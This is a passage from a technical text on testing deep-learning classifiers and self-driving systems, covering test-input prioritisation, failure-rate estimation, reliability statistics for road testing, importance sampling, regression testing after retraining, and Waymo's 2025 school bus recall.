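Weiss and Tonella argue that this was an unfair advantage. Many attacks make the smallest change that works, so they stop as soon as a wrong class becomes the most probable. A picture of a dog might end up with probabilities of (0.48, 0.50, 0.02) for dog, bear and human. Its DeepGini score is 0.52, which puts it near the top of the list. The score is calculated from these probabilities, and it is best at detecting the near-ties that such attacks produce. With corrupted digits instead, DeepGini reached 0.88. Feng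 and colleagues rescaled their scores and Weiss and Tonella did not, so the real gap is probably smaller than it looks.

Stronger attacks have the opposite effect. Two of the five image attacks that Li and colleagues used, BIM and PGD, take many small steps within a fixed limit and keep increasing the error after the network's answer has changed. The network might then give the dog image probabilities of (0.01, 0.98, 0.01). Its DeepGini score would be 0.04, which ranks it behind many clean images that the network classified correctly. On three of the four image datasets, DeepGini's ranking scored between 0.496 and 0.516.

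It did much better on the attacked texts, where the attack programs replace words only until the answer changes. By contrast, many of the attacks on the larger photographs must have failed. If they had all succeeded, at least half of the photographs would have been failures and no method could have scored above 0.75, but DuFP scored 0.851.

Other results seem to contradict the low image scores. Zhang and colleagues attacked half of a set of digits, also using BIM and PGD among other methods. DeepGini found 118 failures per 125 labels, compared with 61 for random selection. Liu and colleagues tested DeepGini on attacked small photographs. It scored 0.942 over the first 500 inputs, compared with 0.686 for random order. Over the whole list, the gap was smaller, with scores of 0.836 and 0.748.

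A ranked list can score no better than chance overall even when its top is excellent. If a list of 1,000 images has 250 failures at the top, 500 correct answers in the middle and 250 failures at the bottom, its APFD is exactly 0.5, yet a tester who labels only the first 250 images finds a failure every time. A mixture of weak and strong attacks could produce such a list.

Methods that use checkpoints from training work better on attacked inputs. On the same photographs, TDPR scored 0.937 and NCIP 0.926 over the whole list, perhaps because changes designed to fool the final weights don't fool the earlier ones. A buyer who receives answers without probabilities or checkpoints could try the method in *Learning-Based Testing for Deep Learning* (Rahman and Eisty, 2025), which trains a stand-in network to imitate the product, makes many slightly altered copies of the stand-in, and ranks attacked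 inputs by how many copies change their answer.

### Many failures with one cause

Finding more failures does not always teach the readers more about the network. Suppose one of the company's cameras has a dirty lens. Of the 1,000 images at the top of the list, 600 come from that camera and include 200 failures, while the other 400 include 40. After 60 images from the dirty camera, the readers have seen about 20 failures and know the cause. Checking the remaining 540 would take 54 hours and find about 180 more failures that cleaning the lens would prevent.

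If the readers skip those and label the next 540 images on the list, perhaps 5% will be failures, or 27 images. The total falls from 240 to 87, and every score based on the number of failures found gets worse, but the 27 may include problems that nobody knew about.

Zhang and colleagues estimated how many causes a method uncovers by using a program to group the misclassified inputs by similarity and counting each group as one fault. They checked this by retraining networks on part of one group. For film reviews, accuracy rose by an average of 79 percentage points on the rest of that group but only 16 points on other groups, so the groups seem to reflect different problems. But the check covered only three groups per dataset. The results also include an impossible entry for Android apps, with an average of 4.25 groups from 0.25 failures.

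In the film review test with an average of 750 labels, DeepGini's 356 failures fell into just 2.3 groups on average. A method called DAT found 193 failures, 46% fewer, but they fell into 16.7 groups. DAT ranks inputs by uncertainty if they resemble the training data and picks at random from the rest. On ordinary digits, it found less than one failure per 125 labels, while DeepGini found 51 in about eight groups.

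Another approach, MCP, chooses evenly from every pair of most likely and second most likely classes, so that one type of confusion, such as dogs that might be bears, doesn't fill the list. It works with ten classes, which form 90 ordered pairs. With 100 classes there are 9,900 pairs, far more than the number of labels available, and the choice becomes nearly random. On one such network, Hu and colleagues found that MCP caught a 0.15 share of the possible failures, compared with 0.65 for the highest-probability score and 0.14 for random selection. ATS loses much less compared with the highest-probability score, averaging 0.67 against 0.70, but took 70 to 85 minutes to rank a test set with 100 classes, which is still short compared with 100 hours of reading.

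Liu and colleagues use a simpler measure of variety, the number of different kinds of mistake, such as "dog taken for bear" or "bear taken for human". With 500 labels on a 100-class dataset, NCIP found 374 kinds and DeepGini 360. The count is easy to reproduce, but it is weak evidence about causes. A single cause, such as a dirty lens, can produce dozens of kinds of mistake, while a classifier that labels film reviews as positive or negative can make only two kinds, however many causes there are.

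### Weighting failures by harm

All these comparisons count every wrong answer equally, although some do far more damage than others. If a tester can put a number on the harm of each kind of mistake, the network's probabilities give an expected harm for each image:

expected harm = Σ p(class i) × harm if the true class is i

The harm is zero when the network's answer is right. For a waste sorter, the harm might be 1 for confusing two kinds of household waste, 2 for putting household waste in the medical bin, and 100 for putting medical waste in a household bin.

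| Image | Food waste | Other household | Medical | DeepGini | Expected harm |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.50 | 0.48 | 0.02 | 0.52 | 2.48 |
| B | 0.10 | 0.80 | 0.10 | 0.34 | 10.10 |
| C | 0.02 | 0.38 | 0.60 | 0.50 | 0.80 |

DeepGini ranks the images A, C, B, while ranking by expected harm gives B, A, C. The network's confidence in its label for image B is fairly high, but a 10% chance of a syringe in the household rubbish matters more than an even chance of confusing a potato peel with a paper bag.

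The same weights can change which ranking looks better. Suppose 15 of the company's 300 failures are dangerous. A ranking that finds 240 failures, three of them dangerous, scores 237 + 300 = 537. One that finds 150, 14 of them dangerous, scores 136 + 1,400 = 1,536.

The weights are a matter of judgement, so the people who set the pass criteria should choose them before anyone sees the results. In a car, the weights also depend on the situation, since missing a pedestrian for one frame matters more at 10 metres than at 200. Weighting doesn't solve the problem of confident errors. If the network sees a syringe and gives the medical class a probability of 0.0001, that class adds only 0.01 to the expected harm.

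### Checks before trusting a ranking

The company can do much of the checking on images it has already labelled, provided they come from the same cameras and conditions as the new images. If the labelled set lacks fog or blur, the tester can add them to labelled images within the limits of the specification. The tester then ranks the images and looks at each condition separately. If the top tenth of the list contains only about a tenth of the failures in fog, random selection would work just as well for fog. The test report should give the failure rate alongside any APFD.

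The labelled failures also show roughly how many errors the simple scores will miss. If the network gave its wrong answer more than 95% probability in 60 of 300 failures, the scores will probably miss a fifth of the failures in the new pile as well. It then makes sense to spend part of the budget on inputs where a second network disagrees, or to try a method that uses the training data.

Once labelling starts, the first 100 images provide another test. Adding up 1 − (highest probability) over those images gives the number of failures to expect if the network's probabilities are accurate. If the highest probability averages 0.55, the readers should find about 45 failures. If they find ten, the top of the list is mostly correct answers that the network was unsure of, and the tester should switch to a method that spreads its choices, such as ATS. If they find 80, the network is overconfident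 on these images, and probably on images further down the list. The readers should also note the apparent cause of each failure, so that they can skip ahead when one cause keeps recurring.

The company should also label some images picked at random from the whole pile, which it needs anyway to estimate its failure rate. If the pile contains 70 errors that the model made with 99% confidence, a random sample of 100 images has about a 50% chance of including at least one of them, and a sample of 300 has an 88% chance.

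## Estimating how often the system will fail

Suppose the company uses 800 of its 1,000 labels on the images at the top of the ranking and the other 200 on a random sample of the remaining 9,200. The readers find 220 failures among the 800 and two among the 200, for a total of 222 failures in 1,000 labels, or 22%. This figure overstates the classifier's failure rate on the full set of images, because the company chose most of the labeled images for being likely failures. A better ranking would raise the figure without any change to the classifier.

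To get a usable rate, the company has to count the two groups separately. The readers checked every one of the top 800 images, so the 220 failures need no adjustment. Each of the 200 random images stands for 46 images (9,200 / 200), so the two failures among them stand for 92:

estimated failures = 220 + 9,200 × 2/200 = 220 + 92 = 312

That is about 3.1% of the 10,000 images. The true number is 300.

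An estimate based on two failures is imprecise, so the company should also report a range. If the failure rate among the 9,200 images were 3.57%, a random sample of 200 would contain two or fewer failures only 2.5% of the time. If it were 0.12%, the sample would contain two or more only 2.5% of the time. These rates give a 95% range of about 11 to 328 failures among the 9,200 images. Adding the 220 gives 231 to 548 failures in the whole pile, or 2.3% to 5.5%. A buyer who requires a rate of at most 5% can't accept the classifier yet.

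If the company had labelled 1,000 images at random and found 30 failures, the range would have been 2.0% to 4.3%. The mixed plan finds seven times as many failures but estimates the failure rate less precisely. A company that mainly wants to repair its network should label more images from the top of the list, while one that has to prove its failure rate is below a limit should label more images from the random sample.

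The readers should also label the random sample most carefully, because missing one failure there lowers the estimate by 46, while missing one at the top of the list lowers it by only one. They can't skip images that are hard to judge either, since the network may fail on those more often.

### When the tests find no failures

A tester who finds no failures still can't claim a failure rate of zero. If the true rate is p and the trials are independent, the chance of n correct answers in a row is (1 − p)ⁿ. The 95% upper limit is the rate at which such a run would happen only 5% of the time:

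(1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05

Taking logarithms gives n × ln(1 − p) = ln 0.05, which is about −3. For small p, ln(1 − p) is close to −p, so

p ≈ 3/n

For the outdoor camera in the earlier specification, 150 daylight images without a failure would support the 2% limit, and 60 night images without a failure would support the 5% limit. These are the smallest possible tests, and good networks often fail them. A network with a true failure rate of 1% has a 22% chance of getting all 150 daylight images right. With 1,000 daylight images, the tester could allow up to 12 failures and still support the 2% limit, and the same network would pass about four times in five.

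Showing that the failure rate is no higher than one in a million takes about three million correct results. At six minutes per label, labeling them would take one full-time reader 300,000 hours, or 150 years. A single failure raises the requirement to about 4.7 million results.

### Test miles and road deaths

The best-known use of this calculation is by Kalra and Paddock, in *Driving to Safety*, a 2016 report for the research organisation RAND. Americans had 1.09 road deaths per 100 million miles in 2013. To show with 95% confidence that self-driving cars do no worse, a developer would need

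3 / (1.09 × 10⁻⁸) ≈ 275 million miles

without a single death. The table gives the miles for this and two harder tasks, with the time that 100 cars would take if they drove day and night at 25 mph.

| Task | Deaths | Reported injuries | Reported crashes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Show a rate no worse than human drivers', with no failures | 275 million miles (12.5 years) | 3.9 million (2 months) | 1.6 million (1 month) |
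| Measure the rate to within 20% | 8.8 billion (400 years) | 125 million (5.7 years) | 51 million (2.3 years) |
| Show a rate 20% better than human drivers' | 11 billion (500 years) | 161 million (7.3 years) | 65 million (3 years) |

Measuring a failure rate to within 20% takes so long because the precision depends on the number of failures observed. It requires about (1.96/0.2)² = 96 failures, and a car that caused deaths at the same rate as human drivers would have to drive 8.8 billion miles to cause 96. Crashes are common enough to measure, but a car that crashes less often doesn't necessarily cause fewer deaths.

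In *Autonomous Vehicle Safety*, a message to a mailing list for safety engineers, Jones (2025) calls the figure of 400 years "just silly" and asks why the fleet should have only 100 cars. If 100,000 cars each drove for an hour a day, 250 days a year, they would cover the 8.8 billion miles in 14 years, and 275 million miles in a little over five months. Jones is right that the number of years depends on the size of the fleet. But 100,000 cars are already a large commercial service, so the public would be taking part in the test, and Kalra and Paddock were asking what a developer can show before release.

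### What can break the calculation

The 3/n rule assumes that trials are independent, the software doesn't change, and test conditions match those in use. Lorenzo Strigini, a reliability researcher whom Jones quotes, concedes that some of these assumptions are usually false, but defends the calculation as a best case. If a developer hasn't driven enough miles to support its claim even under these ideal assumptions, it is certainly claiming too much.

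Independence often fails because tests come in clusters. Suppose a camera network gets all 3,000 frames from 30 drives right. If every frame counts as a separate trial, the upper limit is 0.1%. But if low sun spoils either all the frames of a drive or none, the network has had only 30 trials, and the limit is 10%. For cases in between, statisticians use

effective trials = n / (1 + (m − 1)ρ)

where m is the number of frames per drive and ρ is the correlation between failures in the same drive. With 100 frames per drive and a correlation of only 0.1, the 3,000 frames are worth about 275, and the limit is 1.1%.

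An update breaks the second assumption. *Safety Case Templates for Autonomous Systems* (2021) requires tests to use the same version of the software if they are to support a reliability claim. Taken strictly, this rule resets n to zero whenever a company such as Waymo updates its fleet. Littlewood and Strigini (1993) point out in *Validation of Ultra-High Dependability for Software-based Systems* that even an update meant only to repair a fault can introduce a new one, and that there is no upper limit on how much worse it can make the system.

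If the mix of conditions in the tests differs from the mix in use, the tester can weight the results by how often each condition occurs in use, as with the day and night images. This works only if there are enough tests in each condition. After 100 correct results out of 100 in fog, the upper limit on the failure rate in fog is 3%, no matter how many miles the car has driven in sunshine.

The calculation also depends on the test oracle. *Validation of ultra-high dependability…* (Littlewood and Strigini, 2011), which reviews the argument nearly 20 years later, notes that faster computers have made very long simulated tests practical. The remaining doubt is whether the test equipment and the oracle can be trusted. If the oracle always overlooks one kind of failure, even a billion tests will not detect it.

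### Estimating accuracy with fewer labels

Finding failures and estimating accuracy require different samples. To find failures, as the survey by Hu and colleagues defines the task, the tester wants the sample on which the network is least accurate. To estimate accuracy, the tester wants a sample on which the network's accuracy is as close as possible to its accuracy on the full dataset.

Some researchers have tried to pick such representative samples deliberately, so that they need fewer labels. Cross-entropy sampling (CES) starts with a few random images and adds others to make the sample's internal network outputs resemble those of the whole set. PACE groups the images by those outputs and selects typical members of each group for labelling. *Aries* (Hu, Guo and colleagues, 2022) tested both methods on corrupted images, using 50 to 180 labels, and found neither consistently better than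 random selection. In one test, the error of CES ranged from 0.01 to 2.44 percentage points depending on the number of labels.

Random sampling within groups is safer, because the tester can still calculate a range. Suppose that, of the 80 failures outside the company's top 800, 60 are among the next 2,200 images in the ranking and 20 are among the last 7,000. The best plan gives each group labels in proportion to

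group size × √(r(1 − r))

where r is its failure rate. Here that means about 98 labels for the first group and 102 for the second. Compared with drawing all 200 labels at random from the 9,200, this plan reduces the typical error from about 60 failures to 52. The company would have to guess the rates beforehand, but a poor guess costs only precision, as long as it weights the results by group size.

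### Estimating accuracy without labels

Aries, a method by Hu and colleagues, needs no new labels, but it does need an older labelled test set. It assumes that when the network is equally certain about old and new images, it is about equally accurate on them. To measure certainty, Aries runs each image through the network 50 times with dropout, which switches off random units, and records how often the most common answer appears.

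For example, 800 of 1,000 old images might get the same answer in all 50 runs, with 99% of those answers correct. The other 200 might be 70% correct, so the overall accuracy is 93.2%. Among 1,000 new images, only 700 get a unanimous answer. Aries makes two estimates. The first applies the old accuracies to the new numbers:

0.7 × 99% + 0.3 × 70% = 90.3%

The second assumes that accuracy falls in proportion to the share of unanimous images:

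(0.7 / 0.8) × 93.2% = 81.6%

The final estimate is the average, 85.9%.

Hu and colleagues tested the method with four networks and 13 kinds of corruption, including fog and blur. The estimates were off by 0.03 to 2.60 percentage points, and by less than one point on average for each network. That is impressive for a method that requires only computing time, but it works because two larger errors cancel. The first estimate was too high in 48 of the 52 cases, and the second was too low in 48. On the harder of the two image collections, each was typically off by about seven points or more. The method doesn't guarantee that the errors will cancel on other data.

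The first error arises because Aries counts nearly all confident mistakes as correct answers. Brightening made these mistakes more than ten times as common for one network, which was right on 99.57% of the unanimous images in the original test set but on only 95.10% of the unanimous images after brightening.

The same research group's later experiments, which added confident errors on about one image in 11, suggest when the estimate will be badly wrong. If the network also makes those errors in the 50 altered runs, Aries will overstate accuracy by about nine percentage points. Images that the network only just gets right should make Aries understate accuracy. Hu and colleagues warn that an attacker can invalidate the estimate by moving images towards or away from the boundary between classes.

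The error also depends on the settings. In one case, sorting the images into 10 levels of certainty instead of 50 added almost ten points to the error. Hu and colleagues recommend the settings that did best on these same test sets, so a company with different images should expect larger errors.

For a classifier that fails on about 3% of images, an error of 2.6 points is nearly as large as the failure rate, so Aries can't replace the audit sample. But it could run every night between audits. If the estimated accuracy dropped from 97% to 90%, the company would have a good reason to label another 200 random images immediately.

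### Making rare events common in a simulator

Most drives in a simulator are as uneventful as real ones. Importance sampling makes dangerous situations more common and corrects for this afterwards. *Driving-Policy Adaptive Safeguard for Autonomous Vehicles Using Reinforcement Learning* (2020) sets out the steps. The tester replaces the natural distribution of situations, p, with a harsher one, q, runs N drives, and calculates

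crash rate ≈ (1/N) × Σ I(xᵢ) × p(xᵢ) / q(xᵢ)

Here I(xᵢ) is 1 if drive i ends in a crash and 0 if it doesn't. The likelihood ratio p/q reduces the weight of each crash by the same factor the tester used to make that situation more likely.

Suppose another vehicle cuts in dangerously on one drive in 10,000, and the car crashes in 2% of those cases and never otherwise. The true crash rate is two per million drives. The tester makes the other vehicle cut in on half of 10,000 simulated drives, which leads to 100 crashes. Each has a likelihood ratio of 0.0001/0.5 = 0.0002, so the estimate is

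100 × 0.0002 / 10,000 = 0.000002

or two per million. In natural traffic, the simulator would need 50 million drives to produce 100 crashes, 5,000 times as many.

The method works badly if the tester has misjudged which situations are dangerous. A drive without a cut-in has a likelihood ratio of about 2, so one unexpected crash on such a drive would add 200 per million to the estimate, which would at least alert the tester to the problem. If the tester leaves a situation out of q, the test never includes its crashes, and the tester gets no such warning.

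*Behavioral Safety Assessment towards Large-scale Deployment of Autonomous Vehicles, Part I* (Liu, Wang and colleagues, 2026) proposes a test of this kind that outside assessors can run without access to the car's software. The car first has to cope with set scenarios, much as in a human driving test. It then drives in simulated traffic where dangerous encounters are more common than on real roads, and the assessors use importance sampling to estimate how often it would crash in ordinary traffic. They also count crashes between other vehicles, because the car can cause a collision behind it by braking needlessly.

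In 2023, Shuo Feng, Henry Liu and colleagues reported in *Nature* that training the simulated drivers only on the critical moments of each drive made testing 1,000 to 100,000 times faster. At those rates, 275 million miles would shrink to between 2,750 and 275,000 miles. But the method estimates the crash rate in the simulator. If real drivers cut in twice as often as simulated ones, the true rate in the example is twice the estimate, and more simulated drives would make the estimate more precise without correcting the error. Liu and colleagues accept that the method needs accurate models of both the surroundings and human behaviour.

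Another technique, multilevel splitting, reaches a rare event in stages. Zhao lists several versions that estimate how often random noise changes a network's answer to one image. The program tries 1,000 noise patterns and keeps the 10% that bring the network closest to an error. It makes slightly altered copies of these, keeps the closest 10% again, and repeats this until the kept patterns cause errors. If that takes six rounds, the estimated chance of an error is 0.1⁶, or one in a million. This takes about 6,000 runs of the network, while simple random sampling would take many millions.

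### Adaptive stress testing

Adaptive stress testing looks for the most likely way in which a system can fail. Ritchie Lee and colleagues introduced it in 2015 for a system that prevents collisions between aircraft. At each step of a simulation, a program chooses a disturbance, such as a sensor error or a pedestrian's change of speed. It tries to maximise

p(x₁) × p(x₂) × … × p(x_T)

on condition that the run ends in a failure, where each p is the probability of one disturbance. The program learns from earlier runs by reinforcement learning, a method of trial and error with numerical rewards. Since few runs end in a failure, rewards for failures alone would give it little guidance, a problem that *A Risk-Field Enhanced Closed-Loop Digital Twin Framework for Autonomous Driving Safety Validation* (2026) describes as sparse rewards. Testers therefore often add a reward for near misses.

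For example, a car might hit a pedestrian if a sensor fails completely (probability 0.001) just as the pedestrian speeds up (0.01). The combined probability is one in 100,000. Three small measurement errors in a row, each with a probability of 0.1, might cause the same collision. Their combined probability is one in 1,000. The program should report the second case, and an engineer would want to fix it first.

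The probability of that one sequence is only a lower limit on the failure rate in the simulator, because many other sequences may also end in a collision. The search is more useful as preparation for importance sampling, since it shows the tester which situations should be more common under q.

### Can testing alone show a very low failure rate?

Littlewood and Strigini argued in 1993 that it can't, at least for the strictest requirements, such as fewer than one catastrophic failure in a billion flight hours. They consider an observer who has no prior opinion about a system and sees it run for t₀ hours without failing. For that observer, the chance that it will run for another t hours is

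t₀ / (t₀ + t)

A system that has run for 1,000 hours without a failure has even odds of running another 1,000 without one. Even odds of a billion failure-free hours therefore require a billion hours of failure-free testing, or about 114,000 years.

Repairing each fault as it appears doesn't remove the difficulty of demonstrating very high reliability by testing, because testers tend to find the frequent faults first. In one military-style command system that Littlewood and Strigini analysed, after 40 failures the total testing time was 22 times the average time between failures at that point. After 130 failures, it was 70 times. According to *Software Reliability and the Misuse of Statistics*, IEC 61508 highly recommends statistical testing at its strictest level, but recognises that such tests can hardly demonstrate ultra-high reliability.

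Redundancy can reduce the failure rate, but multiplying two systems' separate failure rates gives their combined rate only if their failures are independent. If each system fails once in 1,000 cases and the product fails only when both do, independence would give a combined rate of one in a million. The developer could then support that figure with about 3,000 tests of each system instead of three million of the pair. But some inputs are hard for both systems. Suppose 1% of inputs are hard, each system independently fails on a tenth of those, and neither fails on the rest. Each still fails once in 1,000 cases, but they fail together once in 10,000, a hundred times as often as the simple calculation predicts. Littlewood and Strigini cite experiments with separately written programs in which redundancy helped, but much less than independence would imply. Without assuming independence, the developer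 would still need about three million tests of the pair to support the one-in-a-million figure directly.

A runtime monitor is a more promising kind of redundancy, because it can be much simpler than the network it watches. It might only check that the planned path is clear and stop the car if it isn't. Engineers can verify such a program by conventional means. If the monitor catches 999 of every 1,000 dangerous network failures, the car meets a limit of one failure in a million cases even if the network fails once in 1,000. But the monitor has to be tested on network failures, and confirming that catch rate by tests alone would take about 3,000 of them. The company's classifier is wrong on 3% of images, so collecting that many failures would take 100,000 labelled images.

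Monitors are also hard to evaluate in operation. Salako and Muhammad explain in *The Impact of Operational-Data Fidelity when Assessing Safety-Critical Autonomous-Vehicle Software* (2026) that if a monitor makes the car brake and no accident follows, the safe outcome doesn't prove that braking was necessary. Assessors have to reconstruct what would have happened if the car hadn't braked. In their example, a log of 50,000 decisions includes two false alarms and two missed dangers. If the log records that there were four failures but not which type each was, assessors may reach dangerously optimistic conclusions, even when they try to use the data cautiously.

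Prior evidence can reduce the amount of testing, and Zhao, Robu and colleagues (2019), in *Assessing the Safety and Reliability of Autonomous Vehicles from Road Testing*, calculated by how much. Their developer aims for a car 100 times as safe as human drivers and, before any road test, has a confidence θ of having achieved it. The method then makes the most pessimistic assumption that this belief allows, which is that a car that misses the goal is only just worse than the limit and so hard to tell from a good one. After n miles without a death, the confidence that the car is at least as safe as human drivers is

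θ(1 − ε)ⁿ / (θ(1 − ε)ⁿ + (1 − θ)(1 − p)ⁿ)

where p is the human death rate per mile and ε is a hundredth of it. With θ = 90%, a confidence of 95% takes 69 million miles instead of 275 million. With θ = 10%, it takes 476 million.

This method reduces the test miles needed, but most of the final 95% confidence was already there before testing began. Zhao and colleagues suggest that the initial 90% could come from simple, verified safety systems, but admit that nobody has worked out how to justify beliefs strong enough for the reliability that people want from self-driving cars. A single death would also undo the reduction, raising the distance required by their method from 69 million miles to about 1.6 billion.

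Developers can instead collect the evidence while the system is in use. *Positive Trust Balance for Self-Driving Car Deployment* (2020) explains that only large-scale use can settle the uncertainty, but the uncertainty makes large-scale use hard to justify. Kalra and Paddock recommend pilot studies and rules that regulators revise as evidence comes in. Salako and Muhammad describe a staged approach in which each period of safe driving helps justify a slightly larger one.

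Expanding a deployment in small stages limits the harm done before someone can stop it, but doesn't remove the risk. Suppose cars have driven ten million miles without a death, and each new stage increases the total mileage by a tenth. For Littlewood and Strigini's observer with no prior opinion, the chance of completing any one stage without a death is 10/11, or 91%. Reaching 275 million miles takes about 35 stages, and the chance of completing them all without a death is less than 4%. A developer who expects to do so must already believe that the cars are much safer than their record shows.

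These replies reduce the amount of testing needed but don't refute the argument, because each relies on evidence from outside the test, such as a verified monitor or a justified prior belief. Littlewood and Strigini meant that the lowest failure rate anyone can show depends on the system and the available evidence, and they complain that others quote them as saying that nobody can show a rate below one in 10,000 or 100,000. Where the evidence falls short, they say the requirement could be less strict for the first years of service, so that accepting the remaining risk would be a political decision instead of being hidden in a technical claim.

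## Retraining and retesting after each update

The company in the worked example now has 222 labelled failures and an estimated failure rate of about 3%. It can retrain the network on these failures, but some of them need a different remedy, and any change to the weights can create new failures.

### Sorting the failures by cause

The tester should first group the failures by their probable cause. For the company, the result might look like this:

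| Probable cause | Failures | Remedy | Test of the remedy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Too few night images in training | 90 | Label more night images and retrain | New night images |
| Dirty lens on one camera | 70 | Clean the lens and add a sharpness monitor | Lenses that the tester has smeared |
| Objects outside the list of classes | 30 | Add a class, or send such images to a person | Other unlisted objects |
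| No visible pattern | 32 | Keep the images for later tests | None yet |

Retraining might help a little with the dirty lens, but the network can't recover detail that never reached the sensor. A monitor that measures sharpness is simpler and also catches blur from other causes. The monitor needs its own test, because one that rejects 5% of good pictures would replace 70 failures with nearly 500 rejected images.

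The company could also sell the classifier for daylight use only until it has fixed the night failures. Waymo did something similar when it kept its cars off freeways. A restriction works quickly, even when nobody knows the cause of the failures, but it costs revenue, so the developer has a reason to lift it early.

The causes in the table are guesses. To check the one given for the night failures, for example, the tester can retrain the model on half of those failures and see whether it improves more on the other half than on the other groups. Zhang and colleagues applied this method to film reviews.

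### What retraining on top-ranked inputs achieves

Adding 222 images to a training set of 50,000 may change the network very little, because training reduces the average error across all the images, and the new ones make up only 0.4% of them. Developers can include each new image several times or collect more images like them. Ten copies of each would raise the share to about 4%, but the network may then memorise those particular images.

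Feng and colleagues tested whether the images DeepGini ranks highest make good training data. They attacked eight networks with four programs that generate adversarial examples and split the resulting images in half. They ranked one half, added the top 10% to the training data (about 2,000 images for one digit-recognition network) and retrained each network. They measured accuracy on the other half, where the original networks scored 0% because every image was a successful attack.

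The retrained networks averaged 96% with DeepGini's choice of images and 83% to 85% with those of nine coverage-based methods. DeepGini had the highest score on all eight networks. Most of the improvement therefore came from having some adversarial images in the training data, and DeepGini's better ranking added 11 to 13 percentage points.

The experiment did not include random selection. Most coverage rankings are nearly arbitrary, so random selection might also have scored around 84%, but that is only a guess. The 96% also doesn't measure resistance to a new attack, because the programs had computed the test images against the old weights, and an attacker would compute new images against the new weights. Feng and colleagues also don't report the retrained networks' accuracy on ordinary images, which adversarial training often lowers.

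Weiss and Tonella confirmed that DeepGini selects better training images than coverage or surprise, and found that simpler uncertainty scores do about as well. They also point out that choosing training data has a different aim from finding failures. The most useful training images are of kinds that the training data barely include, whether or not the network already classifies them correctly. For the company, 500 ordinary night images might therefore be more useful than 90 night failures. Some near-ties are images that people can't classify confidently either, and the network can learn little from those.

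In the 2025 LAION-C study, one model was still far less accurate on images with stickers than on clean images, even after extra training on images with stickers. A company can measure the value of its own ranking by retraining one copy of the network on top-ranked images and another on the same number of random images, then comparing both on images neither has seen.

### Why old failures make a poor test

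After retraining, the network may get nearly all of the 222 images right, but this is weak evidence that it will do well on new images, because a large network can memorise 222 answers. The company should divide each group before retraining, for example by using 45 of the night failures for training and keeping 45 for testing. Photographs of the same object must all go into the same set. Otherwise the measured accuracy will be too high, as it was for the waste classifier.

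Retesting on old failures can be misleading even if the company kept them out of training. Suppose it retrains the network on the same data with a different random seed. The new version also fails on 300 of the 10,000 images, but 100 of these are images the old version got right. It now gets 100 of the original 300 failures right, so a test on those alone suggests that failures have fallen by a third, even though the overall failure rate hasn't changed. The old failures are useful for checking particular repairs, but only a random sample shows whether the network has improved overall.

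A random sample also wears out if the company keeps using it to choose between versions. Suppose 20 retrained networks all have a true failure rate of 3% and the company tests each on 1,000 images. If their errors are independent, the measured rates will have a standard deviation of

√(0.03 × 0.97 / 1,000) = 0.54 percentage points

and the best of the 20 will score about 2% by luck. Real versions share many of their errors, so the effect is usually smaller. The remedy is to choose the version on one set of images and measure its failure rate on another, which the developers haven't used before.

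### How an update breaks correct answers

A regression is a failure that an update introduces in behaviour that was correct before. Regressions are hard to avoid in a network because the same weights affect its answers to every image. If the program takes a small training step to reduce the error on image A, the error on image B changes by about

−η × (g_A · g_B)

Here η is the step size, and g_A and g_B are the gradients for the two images. The dot means multiplying matching entries and adding the results. With only two weights, the gradients might be (2, 1) and (−1, 1), which gives −2 + 1 = −1. If η is 0.1, the error on A falls by about 0.5 and the error on B rises by about 0.1. The answer to B stays correct if its class scored well above the others, but it may change if the top two classes had nearly equal scores.

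Suppose the company retrains with extra night images and compares the two versions on 10,000 new images with the same mix as before:

| | Daylight (9,000 images) | Night (1,000 images) | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Failures before the update | 180 (2.0%) | 120 (12.0%) | 300 (3.0%) |
| Repaired | 20 | 85 | 105 |
| Newly broken | 50 | 5 | 55 |
| Failures after the update | 210 (2.3%) | 40 (4.0%) | 250 (2.5%) |

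The total failure rate has fallen, and the network now meets the earlier specification's 5% limit for night. But it no longer meets the 2% limit for daylight. A company that looked only at the total would release this version.

To compare the two versions, the readers only have to label the images on which the versions disagree. When both give the same answer, they are either both right or both wrong, so the image doesn't affect the difference in their number of failures. The versions disagree on the 160 repaired or broken images, plus any for which both answers are wrong but different. Labelling 160 images takes 16 hours, compared with 1,000 hours for the whole set. These labels give the exact change in the number of failures across the set, but not the failure rate of either version.

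Developers can also try to prevent regressions. In 2021 Sijie Yan and colleagues, who call regressions "negative flips", trained new networks to stay close to the old network's output, especially on examples that the old one got right. But this constraint leaves the new network less room to improve on the old one.

### Choosing a regression suite

A regression suite is a set of tests that the developer repeats after an update. *Regression Testing Optimization for ROS-based Autonomous Systems* (Jiang, Sun and Zheng, 2025) reviews 122 studies of how to run such suites more efficiently, 88 of which concern traditional software. Testers can select the tests that a change might affect, start with those most likely to find faults, or remove tests that duplicate each other.

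Running only the affected tests works in ordinary software because most changes have local effects. A change to a program's printing function is unlikely to affect its login page. Jiang and colleagues explain that this assumption fails in autonomous systems, where a small change can spread from perception to planning and control. Retraining a single network can affect all of its answers, so no test can safely be skipped.

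The old labels remain valid and running the network on stored images takes little compute, so the developer should rerun all the image tests whenever the weights change. The same applies when the camera, the image processing or the hardware's arithmetic changes, although a new camera may make some of the old recordings useless.

Tests in a simulator or on a track are more expensive, so a developer can run a short list every day and the full set before each release. A partial rerun may be enough before a release if the weights are unchanged and the update changes only a rule for one condition, such as fog. The developer should still use recorded data to check that the rule doesn't act in other conditions.

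A good test suite for the company would include a few examples of each past cause of failure, images that the network barely gets right, and every known case in which a mistake would be dangerous. Hundreds of nearly identical images from the dirty camera would add little. The suite also needs ordinary images from each operating condition, because most of the new failures were in daylight, where the company hadn't been looking for them.

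A test suite needs enough ordinary images to catch rare failures. After the update, the model got 50 of the 8,820 daylight images it had previously gotten right wrong, or 0.57%. A random sample of 100 of those 8,820 images has a 57% chance of including none of the 50. With 500 images, that chance falls to 6%.

### Waymo's school bus recall

Waymo's recall of 3,067 driving systems in December 2025 followed a regression introduced by a software update. Its cars already had a feature that kept them out of the way of buses and other priority vehicles. On 20 August 2025, Waymo released software with a new method for predicting what other road users intend to do, and deployed it widely in mid-September. According to Waymo's recall report to NHTSA, the new predictions sometimes led the software to treat a Waymo car waiting for a school bus as an obstruction, and the car then moved off while the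 bus still had its red lights flashing or its stop arm out.

The old feature had not caused this behaviour before the update. Testing the new prediction method alone might have shown only an improvement, because the problem arose when another part of the software used its predictions. Waymo does not say whether the prediction method is a neural network.

Waymo's monitoring found the first known case on 22 September, when a car slowed to 5 mph for a school bus and then drove on. In October, engineers investigated a rise in such events and found the cause. By then a video from Atlanta had shown a Waymo car driving around a stopped bus while children were getting off. On 17 October, NHTSA opened an investigation, *Waymo AV drives around a stopped school bus* (2025), citing media reports.

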